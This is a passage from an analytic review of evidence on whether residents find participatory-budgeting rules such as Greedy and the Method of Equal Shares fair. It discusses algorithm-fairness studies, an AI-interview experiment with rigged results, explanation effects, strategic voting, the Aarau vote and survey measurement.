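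Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) later combined 67 estimates from 21 studies in business and management, with 7,818 participants in total, for *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. On average, people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and were less attracted to organisations that used algorithms. This agrees with the earlier review's findings on hiring and doesn't contradict the more favourable results from other fields.

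These findings apply only partly to budget votes, because most of the studies concern decisions about individuals. A job applicant has reason to fear that software will miss something a person would notice, but a voter has already stated a preference on the ballot, and counting ballots is a mechanical task that shouldn't involve intuition. On Lee's evidence, calling the rule an algorithm should therefore make little difference. The label could still matter if a city called MES an algorithm and described Greedy as counting the votes, since residents might then think that only MES involved a machine. To measure the label's effect, researchers could show everyone the same list from the same rule and vary only whether the description uses the word "algorithm".

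The older studies are also a poor guide to current attitudes to AI. Starke and colleagues first searched for studies in March 2021, well before chatbots came into everyday use. The complaint that an algorithm ignores context made sense for software that scored application forms, but it is less obviously true of a system that asks people about their lives and follows up on the answers.

### Losing a vote after an AI interview

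In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built such a system to see whether it would help people accept decisions they disliked. The 181 participants, all US residents, voted on three proposals about work: raising the federal minimum wage to \$30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones.

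The experiment varied two features in a two-by-two design. The first was a 45-minute interview, about a week before the vote, in which people talked to a voice-based AI system about their lives and their experience of the three issues. The second was a display of what interviewees had said, which people explored after voting. Of the participants, 42 had both, 48 only the interview, 44 only the display and 47 neither.

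The display showed each interviewee as a small figure. A language model had predicted from the transcripts how strongly each person would support the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, and this score determined the figure's position. The model predicted the correct side of an issue 82 per cent of the time. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They listened to recorded excerpts about the person's life and experience, then said how connected they felt to the person and how they thought that person would vote.

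Fulay and colleagues wanted to study losers' consent, so they had every participant lose the final decision. Without counting the votes, the system told participants who had voted for a proposal that it had failed, and those who had voted against it that it had passed.

Participants who saw the display also needed to see a crowd that fitted the announced result. Fulay and colleagues could have changed the predicted scores, but they worried that people would notice if someone who plainly wanted a higher minimum wage had a low score. They changed the make-up of the crowd instead. They gave each of the $n$ interviewees a weight $w_i$ and chose the weights that solve

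$$\min_w \sum_i \left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad \sum_i w_i s_i = \mu,$$

with every weight between 0 and 1. Here $s_i$ is an interviewee's predicted support and $\mu$ is the average support that the crowd should have, which was 25 for participants who had voted for the proposal and 75 for those who had voted against. The solution keeps the weights as equal as it can while reaching that average. The researchers then used the weights to draw a biased sample of profiles. The samples missed the targets but fell on the right side of 50. On the minimum wage, supporters saw a crowd with average support of 41 and opponents saw one with 63. The voices and the scores were genuine, but the balance of opinion was not.

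Fulay and colleagues measured what they call process legitimacy with four sets of questions. The table shows how much each group's answers differed, in approximate standard deviations, from those of people who had neither the interview nor the display. The last column is the sum of the published estimates, including the interaction between the interview and the display.

| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
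|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The display clearly increased trust and understanding among people who had not had an interview. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller, as in the Swedish experiments, and less certain (p = 0.06). Among interviewees, the gain in trust was only 0.18 (0.37 − 0.19), too small to distinguish from chance with 90 people, although Fulay and colleagues describe the gain as a general effect of the display.

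The interview raised agreement with the statement "I felt heard during this process" by two points on a seven-point scale, but it did not significantly increase trust, understanding of the decisions or willingness to abide by them. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the procedural-justice argument, in which people who feel heard come to trust the process. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing.

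Another possible reason is that the interviewees differed from the other participants from the start. They had agreed to a long recorded session and come back a week later, whereas the researchers recruited new people for the groups without an interview. The analysis adjusts for age, politics and other characteristics, but the estimates for the interview are still less certain than those for the display. Answers to the three questions about feeling heard were also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.55, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

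The display also made people see others as more rational and worthy of respect, but it did not make them more curious about the other participants or more willing to interact with them. It did not change their support for the proposals or how certain they were, although they were somewhat more likely to say that their views had changed. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with the other self-reports. For example, nobody tested whether the people who said they understood the decisions better actually did.

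In follow-up interviews with 22 participants, people who had seen the display said the recordings made others seem real, and several liked being able to see where everyone stood. Those who had not seen it complained of a "black box", and one suspected the process was rigged. They asked for vote totals and the other side's reasons. One interviewee said that feeling heard depended on winning, as the third view would predict. Another, who had seen the display, objected that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. Participants were mostly comfortable with AI collecting and summarising opinions, but did not want it to make the final decision.

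These comments suggest that a simple vote count might have had much of the same effect as the display. People without the display learned almost nothing about the other participants, and Fulay and colleagues concede that the condition with neither feature may have been artificially weak. The experiment compared the whole display with no display, so it cannot separate the effect of the recordings from that of the chart or the questions about each profile.

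### Justifying the winner of an election

A much easier approach is to give people a few reasons for the result. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tried this with 465 American online workers. Each played one of 29 voters who had ranked three imaginary cereal brands. The researchers assigned each participant a ranking and paid a bonus that was largest if the participant's first choice won, but the winner was always their second or third choice. Participants rated how satisfied they were with the result and whether the winner deserved to be elected.

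One group got no explanation. A second read up to three reasons that other online workers had written and selected. The third read reasons generated by a program, which compared the candidates on six criteria, such as first-place votes, last-place votes and head-to-head contests, and listed only those on which the winner did best. Both types of explanation raised average satisfaction and acceptance, by 13 to 22 per cent of the gap between the average without an explanation and the maximum score of 5. If the average without an explanation had been 3, the gain would have been about 0.3 to 0.4 points.

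The gains were largest among people whose last choice had won. Explanations also helped most when another candidate had more first-place votes than the winner, and least when first-place votes were the winner's only advantage. Suryanarayana and colleagues think this is because people already know the rule that the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, so other results need more justification. MES can similarly pass over a project with more votes than one it funds, so on this evidence explaining the rule should do more for MES than for Greedy, as it did in Zurich.

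Two sets of ballots appeared twice with different winners. In one of them, assuming the paper lists the possible rankings in alphabetical order, candidate B has 13 first-place votes and C has 11, but C beats B head to head by 15 votes to 14 and has fewer last-place votes. Some participants therefore read true reasons for B to win, while others read true reasons for C to win, based on the same votes.

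### Approval without a fairer rule

This raises a serious objection to using the fourth view as a guide for cities. If officials can justify almost any result, a rise in the ratings may show only that they are good at justifying results. The program in the cereal study left out every criterion on which the winner did badly, so its reasons were accurate but one-sided. People sometimes gave worse reasons, citing criteria on which the winner was not the best candidate.

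In the display experiment, seeing the crowd raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points out of seven among people without an interview. But no vote had decided anything, and the researchers had selected the crowd to fit the result. The participant who suspected a rigged process was closer to the truth than those who trusted it. The deception was reasonable in an experiment, but an official who wanted a particular result could use the same method.

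Supporters of the view can answer that giving reasons is part of treating people fairly. A city that explains its decision then deserves a higher rating than one that funds the same projects without explaining why, because it has followed a better procedure. This is a good answer if the explanation is honest. But the city earns the higher rating by explaining its decision, whichever rule it uses, so the rating gives it no reason to choose MES over Greedy. For the same reason, a study that explains one rule better than the other can't show which rule people prefer.

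Explanations can also lower ratings. Lee, Jain and colleagues found that explaining a division made it seem less fair when the explanation showed that some people had got more than others, and fairer when it showed that the division was equal. In Zurich, the pie charts made Greedy's list seem less fair. Where ratings fell, the explanation had given people information they could use to criticize the result.

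Researchers can check which kind of explanation they have by attaching it to a fair result and an unfair one. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the average ratings of the fair result without and with the explanation, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ the same averages for the unfair one. The explanation helps people to tell the results apart if

$$F_1 - F_0 > U_1 - U_0.$$

If the display raises trust in honest and rigged decisions equally, it raises approval of any decision. Every decision in Fulay and colleagues' experiment was rigged, so they could measure only the display's effect on rigged decisions and can't show whether it would have earned any extra trust for an honest vote.

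The test requires an independent standard of which result is fair, and people who disagree about proportionality will disagree about that standard too. A city can still run a rough version. Before publishing its reasons for the winning list of projects, it could write equally careful reasons for the list the other rule would have chosen, and show each list with its reasons to a random group of residents. If the reasons raise the ratings of both lists by the same amount, they have made residents happier with whichever list they saw, and the city has learned nothing about which rule to use.

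## Asking people about a rule they did not vote under

A city that compares two lists of projects usually has only one set of ballots, which residents cast under the rule in force. It calculates the second list by applying the other rule to those ballots. Even if the calculation is correct, residents who rate the second list may not be rating what the other rule would have produced, because they might have voted differently or proposed different projects if they had known how the city would count their votes.

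### Mechanical and psychological effects

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger described this problem for elections in *Political Parties* (1951). He offered two reasons why countries that give each seat to the candidate with the most votes tend to have two large parties. The mechanical reason is that a party that comes third in most places wins hardly any seats for its votes. The other reason, which he called psychological, is that the party's supporters expect their votes to be wasted and switch to whichever large party they dislike less.

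Budgeting rules can have a mechanical effect, because Greedy and MES select different projects from the same ballots. They can also have a psychological effect, because residents consider what the rule is likely to fund when they propose projects and vote. Recomputing the outcome from existing ballots shows only the mechanical effect.

In the ten-voter example, voters 7 to 10 approve project C, which loses under Greedy and wins under MES. Suppose they have voted under Greedy for years and expect C to lose. They want to back a project that gets built, and they like B a little, so they approve only B. Greedy then funds B, which gets ten votes, and A, which gets six.

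A researcher now runs MES on these ballots. Each of the ten voters has 10 and pays 5 towards B. Voters 1 to 6 then have 30 left between them, which is not enough for A. Add1 raises every voter's share until it reaches 14. Those six voters then have 54 left after paying for B, so MES funds A too. Greedy also funds both A and B.

| What voters 7 to 10 approve | Greedy | MES with Add1 |
|---|---|---|
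| B, because they expect Greedy | A and B | A and B |
| C, because they expect MES | A and B | A and C |

If the city actually switched to MES and these four voters understood the change, they would vote for C and get it. A researcher who has only the ballots in the top row will miss this and conclude that changing the rule makes no difference.

We can write this more generally. Let $W(r, b)$ be the number of voters who get a project they really want when rule $r$ counts ballots $b$, and let $b_G$ and $b_M$ be the ballots that people cast when they expect Greedy and MES. The full effect of switching is

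$$W(M, b_M) - W(G, b_G) = \big[W(M, b_G) - W(G, b_G)\big] + \big[W(M, b_M) - W(M, b_G)\big].$$

The first bracket is the mechanical effect and the second is the psychological one. If B doesn't count as something voters 7 to 10 really want, the sum is $4 = 0 + 4$. A researcher could instead start from the bottom row and run Greedy on ballots that people cast under MES. The mechanical effect would then be 4 and the psychological effect 0. So recomputation can capture none or all of the effect, depending on which rule people voted under. Most recomputed outcomes in the budgeting literature start from Greedy ballots.

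Residents who saw the two identical lists in the top row would have to rate them equally, so the survey would find no preference for MES. Researchers who infer favourability from the ballots would wrongly count voter 8 as a winner, because voter 8 approved B and the city funded it. Asking people separately which projects they want, as a study of favourability should do anyway, would reveal this mistake.

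MES can give voters an incentive of its own, which is to withhold support from a popular project that will win without it. Suppose voters 7 to 10 honestly approve both B and C. MES charges each of them 5 for B, so when Add1 reaches a share of 14 they have only 36 left, 4 short of the cost of C. Voters 1 to 6 can already afford A by then, so MES funds A and B. If the four had left B off their ballots, they would have got C. Under Greedy, their approval of B does no harm to C.

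### Whether people vote with the rule in mind

Theorists have shown that such incentives are common. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) models voters who each have unreliable information about how good the projects are. Under the usual budgeting rules, strategic voters would report that information honestly only in very restrictive conditions.

With other ballot formats and rules, honest voting can be a voter's best strategy. In knapsack voting, each voter selects a set of projects that fits within the budget. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020) prove in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* that nobody can gain by misreporting if voters judge a result by its total distance from their own ideal budget. Under a more general model of what voters want, the guarantee is only partial. We therefore can't call a set of ballots honest without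 knowing the ballot format, the rule and what the voters care about.

These theorems are about strategic voters, but many residents may simply mark the projects they like. The Zurich students seem to have done so. Yang and colleagues asked them to rate how important various considerations were to their choices, on a scale from 1 to 5. A project's topic averaged 4.13 and its location 3.29, but its chance of winning averaged only 1.99. This is some evidence against strategic voting, though the students, unlike residents of a city that holds a vote every year, had no past results or polls from which to judge which projects were likely to win.

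### What respondents have experienced

The further a survey is from a vote under the rule in question, the less of the psychological effect it can show. The Zurich ratings of Greedy and MES are an extreme case because their design excludes the effect. The simulated voters behind the two lists would have chosen the same way under any rule.

It also makes the satisfaction ratings hard to interpret. The researchers asked students how satisfied they were, "considering how you voted", with results they had said were unrelated to the students' votes. A student could answer by counting matches between their own choices and the list, or by imagining how they would feel if the result were real. Neither is the reaction of someone who voted and lost. The fairness ratings are less affected, because people can judge the fairness of other people's budgets without having voted.

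Recomputed outcomes are at least based on real residents' votes. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applies Greedy and MES to 35 votes that the city held between 2019 and 2022. MES chose cheaper projects and spread the benefits more equally than Greedy, but average satisfaction was slightly lower. "Satisfaction" here is calculated from the ballots, so it measures how well each list of chosen projects matches what people marked, and any distortion in the ballots also affects it.

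In another type of study, each person uses one version of a voting system and then rates it. *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) tested ballot formats this way with just over 1,800 online workers. The Zurich students instead used six formats in turn before rating them, and the two studies' results differ on which format is best.

The online workers thought that approving a few projects captured their preferences best, significantly better than dividing 100 points among all the projects. This surprised Fairstein and colleagues, because a division of points shows which projects a person would approve and gives more information as well. The students, who could compare the voting methods, considered ranking five projects or distributing ten points more expressive than just selecting five.

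| Format the Zurich students used | Projects supported (average) | Share of vote for own district | Average place when recommending a format to cities (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select any number | 10.6 | 37% | 4.93 |
| Select 5 | 5.0 | 45% | 3.93 |
| Distribute 5 points | 3.5 | 53% | 4.38 |
| Distribute 10 points | 5.2 | 50% | 3.11 |
| Select and rank 5 | 5.0 | 51% | 2.31 |
| Distribute 10 points among 5 chosen projects | 4.7 | 51% | 2.36 |

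The studies differ in other ways, and dividing 100 points is more tedious than dividing 10. But part of the disagreement probably arises because people who have used only one format have to guess what the others are like. If so, residents who have only voted under Greedy may have the same difficulty answering survey questions about MES.

The table also shows that the ballot format changes how people vote. With four districts, a student who ignored location would give about 25 per cent of their vote to their own district. Students actually gave 37 per cent when they could select any number of projects and 53 per cent when they had five points. The same students, with the same wishes, favoured their own district more when their support was limited.

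### Trying both rules before choosing

*Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which people experienced two electoral rules. The 252 participants took part in 12 sessions of 21 people each, in Britain and France. Each person had a position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. After each election, everyone earned 9 points minus their distance from the winner, or nothing if they were more than 9 away. The points were later converted into money.

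Each group held four elections under plurality, where a person votes for one candidate, and four under approval voting, where a person can vote for as many as they like. Each member then saw how often each candidate had won under each rule and chose a rule for further elections. The researchers picked one member at random and used that person's choice, so nobody could gain by misstating their preference.

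Both rules elect the candidate with the most votes, so they differed only in ballot format. As one would expect, the candidates at 5 and 15 did better relative to the central candidate under approval voting, and the average gap between the top two candidates fell from 2.35 votes to 1.44. Researchers could not have calculated the approval results from the plurality ballots, because a vote for one candidate does not show which others the voter would have approved.

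Approval voting spread the winnings a little more widely than plurality. Over four elections, an average of 19 of the 21 people in a group earned something, compared with 17.6 under plurality. People chose approval voting 61 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent considered it the fairer rule, against 25 per cent for plurality.

Bol and colleagues had also asked people whether they wanted a more equal society. Those who did were more likely to choose approval voting, but only if it had produced clearly more equal winnings in their own session. So people seem to have judged the rules by the results they had seen. A survey that describes a rule to people who have never used it can't measure this.

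The evidence is limited because the 12 sessions gave people only 12 different histories to learn from. Learning was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in a city. Participants saw eight results within an hour and were told exactly what each was worth to them, whereas a city votes on its budget perhaps once a year, and residents may never work out what another rule would have given them.

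### The Aarau vote

The Swiss city of Aarau used MES for a real budget and surveyed its residents before and after. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues designed the process with the city and report the results in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Residents submitted 161 ideas in the spring of 2023, and 33 reached the ballot. In June, 1,703 people voted on how to spend 50,000 francs, each distributing ten points among at least three projects.

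MES funded 17 projects, whereas Greedy would have funded 7. Five of the city's 18 districts got more projects under MES, and none got fewer. The most prominent project that Greedy would have funded but MES did not was a "wild bees' paradise". It was the third most popular project, supported by a third of voters, but would have cost 20,000 francs, 40 per cent of the budget.

The figure of 7 comes from applying Greedy to ballots that people cast under MES, whereas recomputations usually go the other way. If Aarau had announced Greedy from the start, the list of projects might have been different. According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025), people already knew how the city would count the votes when they proposed projects. The average proposal cost about 14 per cent of the budget, roughly half the average in 345 earlier votes elsewhere that used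 the standard method. Under MES an expensive project needs more support, so people had a reason to keep costs down.

That comparison is between Aarau and other places, so we can't be sure that MES caused the difference. If it did, a real Greedy vote would have had more expensive projects on the ballot and might have funded even fewer than seven.

People might also have voted differently under Greedy. Supporters of a small project might have moved their points to one with a better chance, as voters 7 to 10 did in the example. More of them would then have ended up with a winner, and the Greedy list would have looked less lopsided than the recomputed one. The organisers worried about such tactics. Pournaras explains that they required voters to choose at least three projects to stop them from putting all ten points on one. Voters could still have given eight points to a favourite and one each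 to two others, but few did.

Nearly 3,600 people answered survey questions before the vote and 808 did so afterwards. The researchers could match 252 people across the stages, by coincidence the same number as in the laboratory study.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred MES | 54% | 80% |
| Considered MES fairer | 45% | 89% |

Before the vote, people were divided about which method they preferred, and a small majority did not consider MES the fairer one. Afterwards, nearly nine in ten considered it fairer. The second survey asked about the lists alone and then again with an explanation of the methods. The explanation added only about five percentage points to either figure. Pournaras and colleagues infer that the results of the vote were enough to win people over.

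Even supporters of the bee project preferred MES and considered it fairer. This counts against the view that people just approve of whatever gave them what they wanted, but these voters did not clearly lose overall. Everyone had to support at least three projects and more than half of the projects won, so many who lost the bee project must have seen another project they supported win.

### Did voting under MES change people's minds?

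Between the two surveys, people voted under MES and saw the results, but much else changed too. The evidence is therefore not causal, although Pournaras and colleagues describe it that way.

The first survey presented an invented case with five voters and five projects, and three methods labelled "most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters", while the second presented the real results. Someone might therefore prefer Greedy's list in the first survey and MES's list in the second without having changed their mind. Repeating the invented case after the vote would have shown how much of the shift was due to the example.

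The choices were also unbalanced, because two of the three lists in the second survey came from MES, with different ways of spending leftover money. The researchers report the answers as a comparison between two rules. If they added the two MES lists together, a person choosing at random would have picked MES two times out of three. The 80 per cent result is not so far above that, though the 89 per cent for fairness would still be impressive.

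Because MES was new to almost everyone, the organisers explained it during the campaign at meetings and on a website, with diagrams and worked examples. After the vote, they held a media conference and published charts comparing how the two rules divided the money among districts. Respondents to the second survey could have seen all of this. The five points therefore measure the effect of one more explanation, and don't show that people would have come to favour MES without any.

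Even that measurement has problems. The study's supplement puts the same image, with the lists and the explanations, beside both sets of questions. The main text also reports that the five points are mostly statistically significant, while a caption reports that they are not.

MES was also the official method by then. Just before choosing a list, respondents read a reminder that the city had used a new calculation method called equal shares. One list was the real result, which at least some of them would have recognised. Since Greedy would have funded only seven projects, including the bees, choosing its list meant taking money away from at least 11 projects that had already won. Many people would hesitate to do that even if they had no opinion about the rules.

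This suggests that residents get used to a new rule quickly, which may reassure city officials who are nervous about adopting MES. But residents might get used to Greedy just as quickly. To find out, researchers would need to run the same two surveys in a similar town that introduced participatory budgeting with Greedy.

Most people also dropped out, and only 252, about 7 per cent of the first sample, answered both surveys. Because the comparison uses the same people, the shift can't come from a change in who was answering, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the first sample changed their minds. If none of them did, the shift across the whole sample would be less than 2 percentage points in preference and about 3 in fairness. That is surely too pessimistic, but people who answer a second long questionnaire about a city budget are probably the ones who liked the process.

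The published p-values are puzzling too. A change from 45 to 89 per cent among 252 people would give a p-value far below one in a million on any ordinary test of paired answers, but the reported value is 0.028. The test must have used far fewer answers or a different unit of analysis, perhaps the 24 subgroups of satisfied and dissatisfied winners and losers that the researchers divided the voters into.

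Pournaras and colleagues also examined who changed their minds. They trained a model to predict each person's shift from their other answers, with about 86 per cent accuracy, and found that people who moved towards MES were more altruistic and more willing to compromise. They say that such traits "causally explain" the shift, but a predictive model can't establish causation. The traits themselves also need closer examination.

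The survey measured willingness to compromise by asking which method would best help people accept a result in which none of their projects had won, so the model predicted one opinion about the rules from another. People who moved towards MES also had more of their own projects among the winners, while those who moved towards Greedy were more often dissatisfied, poorly represented or supporters of the bees. A less flattering reading is that people came to prefer MES when its result had favoured them.

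Aarau shows that a real electorate can use MES, see it pass over a popular project, and still call it the fairer rule by a wide margin. For a city that wants to know whether MES will cause an outcry, this is more useful than any number of ratings by students. It is much weaker evidence that voting under MES caused people to think it fair.

Answering that question takes random assignment, and since everyone in a vote shares the same rule, researchers would have to assign rules to whole groups. The Swedish school classes that Esaiasson and colleagues studied are a possible model, because each class made a real decision by a procedure assigned to it at random. Such studies need many groups, since people in the same group see the same result and tend to react alike. With $m$ people per group and a correlation $\rho$ between their answers, the sample is worth only

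$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then 40 classes of 20 pupils, 800 in all, are worth about 276. By the same reasoning, Aarau is one group, however many of its residents fill in the questionnaire.

### When a recomputed outcome is good enough

Experiments like that are expensive, and researchers can reasonably defend relying on recomputed outcomes instead. If a rule gives nearly the same result however people fill in their ballots, it hardly matters that they filled them in for another rule, and there is evidence that MES is such a rule.

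Fairstein and colleagues divided their online workers among four imaginary elections and six ballot formats, with about 75 people for each pairing of election and format. They repeatedly drew 40 ballots from each pairing and computed the winners. Under MES, most projects either won every time or lost every time, whichever format people had used. The results also stayed much the same when only a quarter to a half of the voters took part. Under Greedy, the winners depended on the format and on which ballots were drawn.

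Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this in Zurich. They computed the results of the students' own votes in each of the six formats. Switching formats changed whether a project was selected for an average of 1.13 of the 24 projects under MES and 1.69 under Greedy. Changing the rule made more difference. Faliszewski and colleagues took real elections in which voters had scored projects and converted the scores into approvals. MES was again robust to the change.

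*Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), however, reports that the voting format influenced how expensive the chosen projects were, both for individual voters and in the totals. It uses data from a Stanford platform that has run more than 150 real budgeting processes, where some residents voted twice on the same projects in different formats. Unlike the online workers, these residents had a real interest in the result. The two findings are compatible because a change in what people select need not change which projects win.

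The larger problem is that results can hold up across ballot formats and still change when people have a reason to vote strategically. In a format experiment, people express the same wishes in different ways, some giving a bit more to one project and some a bit less, and with many voters these differences largely cancel out. Strategic changes add up instead, because everybody who wants the same unpopular project has the same reason to abandon it.

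Suppose the ten voters honestly distribute ten points each instead of approving projects. Voters 1 to 6 give five points each to A and B, and voters 7 to 10 give all ten to C. MES still funds C and one of the other two, so it passes the test of robustness to format. But if the same four voters give up on C and support B, MES funds A and B, which could not have been predicted from the format.

The format experiments also gave people little reason to behave strategically. Fairstein and colleagues paid a fixed sum and a bonus for remembering one's own vote correctly, so participants earned the same whichever projects won. The Zurich students could earn more if their projects won, but did not know what the others were likely to choose. In both studies the list of projects was fixed in advance, so the rule could not affect what people proposed. The finding that MES copes well with low turnout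 is also limited, because Fairstein and colleagues removed voters at random and acknowledge that real abstention is unlikely to be random. If the supporters of one neighbourhood's projects stay at home because those projects never win, their preferences are missing from the ballots.

The defence has a further weakness for Aarau, because the recomputed list there was Greedy's, and Greedy's results do depend on how people fill in their ballots. The stability of MES is more useful for cities like Amsterdam and Warsaw, where Greedy is in force and researchers recompute the results under MES.

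A recomputed list is therefore less trustworthy the more likely people are to have voted with the old rule in mind. In a city's first budget vote, residents have no past results to learn from, so their ballots are probably close to what they would have cast under any rule. After ten years of Greedy, groups that always lose may have stopped proposing projects, and a recomputed MES list can't include a project that nobody proposed. A proportional rule is supposed to help these groups, so in such a city recomputation may well understate what MES would do for them.

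A city could check this fairly cheaply by setting aside two small budgets of equal size, offering the same projects for both, and randomly assigning residents to vote on one or the other after telling them which rule will count the votes. If the two sets of ballots look alike, the residents aren't adjusting to the rule, at least not yet, and recomputed lists are probably safe to use. If they differ, the city could run both rules on both sets of ballots and fill in all four cells of the ten-voter table with results from real people. Residents could then rate their own group's result alongside the other group's, each produced by the rule that group voted under.

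## Whether the survey questions separate fairness, trustworthiness and satisfaction

A city can learn from residents only what it asks them, even if they have voted under both rules. Residents may think the result is fair, trust the way the city counted the votes, or just like the winning projects, and a good questionnaire lets them say which. Researchers have used anything from eight separate questions to a single question that combines several ideas.

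### One question about several things

An experiment in July 2021 tested whether the ballot format affects how legitimate people think a vote is. Four of the six researchers who ran it later worked on the Zurich budgeting experiment. The 120 participants came from 22 countries and took part online through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. They voted on their favourite colours, a low-stakes subject, and on four questions about the COVID-19 pandemic, such as lockdowns and vaccines. Everyone used four ballot formats in the same order and rated each format from 0 to 4, once for colours and once for COVID-19.

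| Ballot format, in the order used | What the voter does | Median rating, colours | Median rating, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Choose one option | 3 | 1 |
| Combined approval | Approve, disapprove or stay neutral on each option | 3 | 3 |
| Range voting | Give each option 0 to 4 points | 3 | 3 |
| Modified Borda count | Rank up to four options, with more points for higher places | 3 | 3 |

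The medians don't show all the differences. For colours, participants rated range voting significantly higher than every other format and majority voting significantly lower. For COVID-19, they rated range voting and the modified Borda count higher than the other two. The tests found no significant difference between majority voting and combined approval, despite medians of 1 and 3. The clearest difference between the topics was for majority voting, which participants thought much less legitimate for COVID-19 than for colours. They thought range voting slightly more legitimate for COVID-19.

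The researchers conclude that detailed ballots have the greatest advantage over majority voting when opinion is polarised. They measured polarisation for each COVID-19 question, and the ballot format affected the winner least on a question with relatively little polarisation. But participants rated the formats for COVID-19 as a whole, so their ratings can't be compared between more and less polarised questions. The conclusion about legitimacy therefore rests on comparing the pandemic with colours, two topics that also differ in importance.

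About two-thirds of participants kept the same favourite option in all four voting formats. These participants rated range voting and the modified Borda count higher than the rest did. The researchers suggest that people with settled opinions welcome the chance to express them in detail, while undecided people find it a burden. Participants who paid little attention would also look undecided on this measure.

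All of these ratings are hard to interpret because the statement that participants assessed combined several claims. It began "I would comply with the result and accept it as fair", and went on to describe the result as reflecting their own and others' opinions. Someone who would comply with an unfair result has no good way to answer, and neither does someone who thinks the result is fair but far from their own opinion, like many people who lose a vote.

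The wording also favours detailed ballots. A person who can choose only one of five lockdown policies reveals little about what they think of the other four, so the result can hardly reflect their opinions well. Participants could have rated majority voting lower for this reason alone, even if they thought it perfectly fair and would have complied, and the main finding would then be only that detailed ballots record more of people's opinions.

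The researchers checked whether people's opinions on COVID-19 had influenced their ratings. They sorted participants into three groups by opinion on each COVID-19 question and compared the groups' ratings of each format. None of the 16 comparisons was significant, which they took as a sign that the rating question measures what it should. However, with about 40 people per group, the comparisons could detect only large differences. The check also grouped participants by what they wanted, not by whether they got it, and it can't show which part of the statement participants were answering.

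### What a common factor shows

One justification given for asking a single question is that people who rate a decision highly on acceptance, fairness, trust or representation tend to rate it highly on all of them. The evidence comes from *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy* (Weil and Hänggli Fricker, 2023). In October 2020, the study asked 90 people, mostly students at the University of Fribourg, to each read three descriptions of imaginary budget decisions in their own municipality. The descriptions varied in who had proposed the projects, whether and how citizens voted, and whether the respondent's most or least favoured project won. Respondents answered eight questions about each description on a scale from 0 to 10, with two questions each on acceptance, fairness, trust and influence.

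Weil and Hänggli Fricker then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation in them. This score captured 74 per cent of the variation in the eight answers, and every question was closely related to it. They therefore treated all eight as measures of a single thing, procedural legitimacy.

The figure of 74 per cent implies a typical correlation of about 0.7 between two questions. That is high, but some pairs were much more strongly correlated than others. The appendix gives enough detail to calculate each correlation.

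| Pair of questions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The process was fair; I was treated fairly | 0.90 |
| I could accept the decision; I would go along with it | 0.79 |
| I could accept the decision; the process was fair | 0.70 |
| I could accept the decision; I could influence the outcome | 0.53 |

The two fairness questions were almost interchangeable, but answers about acceptance and influence had a correlation of only 0.53, so one accounts for just 28 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have been willing to accept a decision they felt they could not influence, or the reverse. This contrast between influence and acceptance is the largest pattern remaining in the data after the main score.

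The survey design is also partly responsible for the high correlations. On average, a quarter of the descriptions had the municipal executive decide without a vote, and respondents rated this lower on fairness, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Judging by the published estimates, whether citizens could vote accounts for about a third of the variation in the combined score. Residents vote under both Greedy and MES, so this difference would be absent from a survey comparing the two rules, and answers to the three questions might be less correlated.

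Even a perfect common factor would not prove that fairness and trust are the same thing, because one may cause the other. Suppose someone's view of a rule's fairness stays at $F$. Each time they think about the rule, their trust in it, $T$, moves halfway towards that view:

$$T_t = \tfrac{1}{2}T_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T_t - F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t (T_0 - F).$$

After five rounds, only 1/32 of the original gap between the two ratings is left. A survey at that point would show almost the same rating for both, although they began as different judgements. News of a miscount could still lower this person's trust without changing their view that the rule is fair.

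VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, prove a general version of this. If two factors influence each other, or one influences the other, then under certain conditions, after enough time, a single factor will be enough to explain the answers to a survey taken at one point in time. Their example is anxiety and depression. Several researchers had concluded from such surveys that anxiety and depression questionnaires measure only general distress, but the same pattern would appear if anxiety made people depressed and depression made them anxious.

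The proof assumes that new influences on the two factors die away over time, so that the factors can stabilize together. This assumption may suit moods in middle age better than opinions about a budget that someone read about a minute ago. Even without it, answers from a single time can't show whether two ratings agree because they measure the same thing or because one leads to the other. If fair treatment makes people more willing to accept decisions, as procedural-justice researchers believe, the two ratings should be correlated.

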